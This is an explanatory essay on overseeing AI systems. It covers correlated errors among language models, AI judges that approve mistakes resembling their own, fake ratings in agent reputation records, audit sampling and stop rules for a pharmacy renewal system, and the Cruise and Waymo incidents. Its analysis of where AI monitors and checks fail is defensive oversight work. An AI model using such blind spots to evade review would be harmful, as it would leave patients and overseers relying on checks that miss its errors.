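A second AI system would be much cheaper than two pharmacists, but researchers have repeatedly found that language models fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

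*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

The formula for pooling hospitals also works for AI reviewers if each reviewer counts as one case and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges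 would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and included sentences on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six. The comparison favours people, because a mistake most of them share counts as the right answer.

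Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

| Group of AI systems | Number | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent judges |
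|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five weaker ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The last row uses correlations from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested the models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

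A different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between the errors of leading models and those of small, weaker ones. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, so a clinic that used one as a checker would get many false alarms.

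Agreement between models is stronger evidence of a correct answer on some tasks than on others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models solve problems separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions from one model. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this method chose a correct solution for 17, which were all the problems that had a correct solution among the 12. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions got 11 problems right. Models that get a mathematics problem wrong usually give different wrong answers, and the four models never all gave the same one. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of graduate science questions, where they sometimes share a misconception, and on 14% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test.

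A prescription renewal is closer to the multiple-choice test, because it has so few possible answers that two systems will often agree even when both are wrong. The manager would learn more by asking a second system for something with many possible answers, such as the patient's latest kidney result and every drug that interacts with the pills. If both systems independently give the same figure and list, their agreement is less likely to be a coincidence.

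### Using one AI system to vouch for another

An AI reviewer tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same one. They also underrated more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

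Testing a reviewer on the wrong cases can hide this weakness. Suppose the pharmacist writes 100 bad renewals and the AI reviewer catches 90, but it would miss half of the bad renewals that the clinic's system actually makes. Her test then greatly overstates the share of the system's errors that the reviewer would catch. A better test would use the system's own failures. The clinic has none on record, but other adopters may, which is a good reason for adopters to share them.

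A second system can still save the pharmacist work. She could read every request on which the two systems disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. She needs the sample because any errors the systems share would be among the requests on which they agree. If she reads 100 of those requests and finds no bad renewals, up to 3% of the rest could still be bad.

Other AI systems can also serve as precedents. A rival product's good record at another clinic shows that software can do the task, but the rival may have different instructions, data and safeguards. Its failures may be more useful, because models often make the same mistakes. A request that made one product fail is a good test for another, and the manager can run it in minutes.

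### Reputation records for AI agents

Software agents that buy services from each other can't get a reference from a former customer, so some developers want to give them public ratings. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchains (shared public ledgers), gives each agent an identity and lets others record feedback about its work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in January 2026 to mid-May.

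| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 out of 100 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

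Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can do so from another account. The researchers looked for this by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers who shared a source. Unrelated people could get their first funds from the same place, so a shared source doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also rated many agents in sequence with the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

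The ratings are also easy to distort because the standard sets no common scale. Some people enter a score out of 5, some a score out of 100, and some revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and one extreme entry could bring that average down to zero. Capping scores at 100 would prevent this, but ten perfect scores, which would cost about three cents on Base, could still raise an agent with ten ratings from an average of 80 to 90.

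Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings harder to post, but an owner could still pay their own agent through a second account and get the money back. A supplier could also give real customers discounts in exchange for good ratings. Buyers also need to know whether the work met a standard, which proof of payment doesn't show.

A genuine record can mislead too, because ratings belong to an identity, not to the software behind it. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so someone could buy a well-rated one and attach a worse agent to it. An honest owner creates a similar problem by replacing the underlying model. Each rating should therefore include the version of the agent that did the work.

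*AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent which turns such a score directly into a payment decision may risk an unlimited amount. It proposes limiting payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to each part of a network. False identities can't raise these limits by vouching for each other. If the limits allow a fraudster's group $50 in total, the group can put no more than $50 at risk, however many identities it has.

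## Watching the system and withdrawing trust

Even if the evidence is good enough for the pharmacist to stop reading every renewal, the system can still get worse. The supplier may update it, the clinic's patients may change, or a fault may appear that was too rare to show up in a short record. So someone has to keep auditing a random sample of decisions and checking what happens to the patients. The manager also has to decide in advance which results will make him stop the system, and somebody must be able to do its work when he does.

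### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Imagine that 100 clinics like this one share the system and a team of auditors. The system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the auditors read a random 2% of them, or 20. Then an update raises the failure rate to 1%, which means 10 bad decisions a day.

The auditors now find an average of 0.2 failures a day, so the first one takes about five days to appear, but it could take much longer. As in the zero-failure calculation, they must check 299 cases to be 95% sure of seeing a failure. That takes 15 days, and by then the system has made about 150 bad decisions.

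A fault that caused failures less often would do as much damage before anyone noticed. The auditors have a 2% chance of reading any given failure, so the first one they catch is, on average, the fiftieth, and about 150 must occur before they are 95% likely to have caught one. If the update had raised the failure rate to only 0.1%, 150 failures would have taken five months instead of 15 days.

Small institutions have a different problem, which is that audits can take months to catch a failure. A clinic that handles 300 requests a month and audits a tenth of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure after only 30 had occurred, but at a 1% failure rate, 30 failures would take ten months to occur. Clinics therefore have a good reason to share their audits.

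These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure they read, and read it the same day. If they recognise only half, the delay doubles. A week's backlog adds another 70 bad decisions.

### Larger audits and risk-weighted audits

Auditing 10% of decisions cuts the delay to a fifth, but at two minutes a decision it takes more than three hours a day instead of 40 minutes. Auditing risky decisions more often takes less time. Suppose a tenth of requests involve a dangerous medicine or a complicated patient, and 80% of failures occur among them. The auditors could still read 20 decisions a day but take 16 of them from this group.

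| Daily audit | Average wait for the first audited failure | Wait for 95% certainty | Bad decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 5 days | 15 days | 150 |
| 100 at random | 1 day | 3 days | 30 |
| 16 risky and 4 ordinary, with 80% of failures among the risky | Under 1 day | 2 days | 20 |
| 16 risky and 4 ordinary, with all failures among the ordinary | 22 days | 67 days | 670 |

The risk-weighted audit beats a random audit five times its size if the manager has guessed correctly where the failures are, but it is much worse than his original audit if he has guessed wrong. Since he can't know where a new fault will appear, he would do better to keep the 20 random cases and add the 16 risky ones.

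### Tracking outcomes

Tracking outcomes can catch some failures that auditors miss when a patient's file is incomplete. The clinics could count how many patients go into hospital, report side effects or have an abnormal blood test within 90 days of a renewal, and compare the figures with those from before the system took over.

This evidence accumulates slowly and is noisy. It is most useful when someone other than the supplier collects it. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing the buses, and kept recording violations after the company updated its software.

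### Stop rules

The manager should write his stop rules before he needs them, because people tend to overreact to a bizarre error and excuse a plausible one. Suppose the clinics accept one failure in 1,000 decisions. The auditors, who read 20 decisions a day, would then find a failure every 50 days on average even if the system failed no more often than the clinics accept. A rule that stopped the system after every failure would stop it needlessly about seven times a year.

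If the rule is to stop after three audited failures in 30 days, a system that fails at the accepted rate has about a 2% chance of triggering it in any 30 days, while a system that fails 1% of the time has a 94% chance. But the second system would make 300 bad decisions in 30 days, so the clinics also need a faster rule for the worst errors. For example, they could stop the system the same day if it makes an error that might kill a patient and repeats it when the pharmacist reruns the request.

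The rules should also name a person who can stop the system without asking anyone whose budget depends on it.

### How to read a first failure

If the auditors find that the system has renewed a drug that raises potassium for a woman with failing kidneys, someone should contact her at once. The pharmacist can then rerun the request ten times to help find out which of three explanations is most likely.

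The failure may be one of those expected by chance at the accepted failure rate. This is plausible if the system gets most of the reruns right, handles similar requests well and has had no other audited failure for two months. A second failure in the same week would be harder to dismiss, because at the accepted rate two failures occur in fewer than 1% of weeks.

If the system makes the same mistake every time, it has a repeatable fault, and so does every other copy. The pharmacist can change one detail of the request at a time to find what triggers the mistake, while someone searches the logs for other patients who fit the pattern. A trigger that occurs in one request in 500 would affect two patients a day across the 100 clinics.

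A pharmacist with the same gap in her knowledge would meet such a patient about once every 50 days. Her colleagues at the other clinics would probably not share the gap, and she would correct herself once someone told her. Her manager could reasonably take a week to arrange training, but if the clinics took a week to deal with the software, another 14 patients would get the wrong decision.

The third possibility is that conditions have changed. Perhaps the clinics have started taking patients from a kidney unit, or a laboratory now reports in different units. Failures that begin on a particular date, or come mainly from one clinic, suggest this. The new kinds of cases should go to a pharmacist until the system has a record on them.

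One failure is also evidence of others that nobody saw. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Georgia. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened. In the clinics, each failure found by a random 2% audit represents about 50 in total.

### Cruise's collision in October 2023

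On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

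The next day, Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

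Cruise was more open with NHTSA, though not in writing. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the company gave the agency the full video on 3 October but left the dragging out of its crash reports of 3 and 11 October. It first reported the dragging on 3 November. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (IMPO, *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash*). Its chief executive left, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff (GM Authority, 2024).

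The consent order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge safety. The benchmarks had to include any results that would make Cruise reduce its operations. Such a stop rule would have been more useful before the crash. Cruise could choose the benchmarks itself, but it had to agree with NHTSA on which safety measures to report.

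### Waymo's failures to stop for school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

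| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known failure |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause; NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Every affected car receives the fix |
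| 2 December | Waymo decides to file a recall |

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first failure about a week after most cars received the software, but finding the cause and fixing every car took another eight weeks. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. No car hit anyone in these incidents, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the fault.

Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault. Austin's school district counted 19 violations by 20 November and said five came after Waymo had told it the software was fixed, according to The Washington Times. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the fix was good enough. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day by keeping its cars away from school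 buses at pickup and drop-off times. In hindsight, it should have agreed to do so, since the district's count had reached 23 by January.

At least one of the later failures had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. From the street, the car's failure would have looked just like the earlier ones, but an update that fixed only the recalled fault would not have prevented it.

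On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and police can cite only violations that someone has recorded. Better evidence would be how many stopped school buses the cars have met since March and how many they passed.

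### How candour and repair affected the authorities

Cruise lost its permits 22 days after its collision. Waymo kept operating, and California's DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, four days after the last car received the school-bus fix (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The state's utilities commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a wider area in August 2026 (CPUC, *Advice Letter Status Certificate*, 2026).

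Candour mattered in Cruise's case, because misrepresentation was one of the DMV's two grounds for suspension. The DMV said the omission had made it harder for the agency to judge whether the cars were safe. Waymo's recall report, by contrast, identified the faulty release, explained the cause and gave the dates.

Both companies could update every car they ran, so that ability alone can't explain the difference. But Waymo had repaired its cars before it filed the recall, so NHTSA had no need to demand that they come off the road for repairs. Cruise's recall came after its suspension. Fleet-wide repair also has a drawback, since an inadequate fix leaves every car with the fault.

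The harm was also very different. Cruise's car had dragged a person along the road, while Waymo reported that the fault in its cars had caused no collisions. The recorded school-bus violations were mostly in Texas and Georgia, where California's DMV has no authority. The two cases therefore can't show how leniently the DMV would have treated Cruise if Cruise had been open from the start.

The DMV's later action against Waymo is a closer comparison. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them continue on city streets. Three cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says that rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV impose targeted restrictions like this one. If so, the DMV may have barred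 Cruise's driverless cars entirely in 2023 partly because it had fewer options then.

### Conditions for restoring autonomy

Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, in May, after its cars entered construction zones. It recalled about 3,900 cars in June and resumed freeway rides in July, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* observes that whatever it had changed did not fully solve the problem. After the November ban, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

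CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. These are the right situations to test, but Waymo also needs to know how many of them its cars must handle and how many mistakes the DMV will allow. Ordinary freeway miles would provide little evidence, because most contain no construction zone.

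Similarly, if the clinics' fault affects patients with kidney disease, all 299 clean decisions that support a limit of 1% must be for those patients.

Before the system handles these patients unwatched again, the manager could require that:

- The supplier has found the cause and can reproduce the failure in the old version.
- The new version handles the original request, along with variations that the supplier has not seen. The pharmacist has checked every old request on which its decision changed.
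- The clinics have traced the other patients whom the fault affected.
- The auditors know why they did not catch it sooner and have changed the audit.
- The pharmacist has again reviewed each decision for kidney patients before it takes effect, until the system has met the target set for them.
- Someone other than the supplier has agreed that the evidence is good enough.

If nobody can find the cause, the manager can't know which requests are safe. He should return the whole system to the first stage of review or replace it.

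### When nobody is left to take over

Suspending driverless freeway rides was fairly easy for Waymo because it had alternatives. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company's cars could still carry passengers on city streets and that it continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel.

An institution that has dismissed its human staff may have no such choice. At two minutes each, 1,000 renewals a day take about 33 hours of work, or full shifts for about five pharmacists. If the clinics had dismissed those pharmacists and needed two months to replace them, about 60,000 requests would arrive in the meantime. The new staff would also need time to learn the work, and there might be nobody left with enough recent practice to teach them.

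A lack of staff can make it reasonable to keep using a bad system. When the failure rate rises to 1%, the system makes 10 bad decisions a day. If pharmacists can take over, the manager should stop it. But suppose nobody can, and 2% of patients whose renewals stall go without their medicine long enough to be harmed. Stopping the system would then harm 20 patients a day, while leaving it on would harm at most 10, so the manager would have good reason to break even a sensible stop rule.

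A fallback can also fail. Pulling over normally gets a car out of traffic, but Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath. Waymo's car requested help from a human, who gave the wrong answer. Some fallbacks work for one copy of a system but not for all copies at once. An agency might send a temporary pharmacist to one clinic, but it could hardly supply 100 clinics on the same morning.

The clinics should therefore keep enough pharmacists to handle urgent requests, and give them some ordinary renewals each week so that they stay in practice. For less urgent requests, they could plan short extensions for stable patients on low-risk medicines until someone can read their files. They should include the cost of these measures when they calculate how much money the system saves. They can test the plan by switching the system off for a day every few months. If requests are still waiting a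 week later, the clinics need more pharmacists before they can rely on their stop rules.
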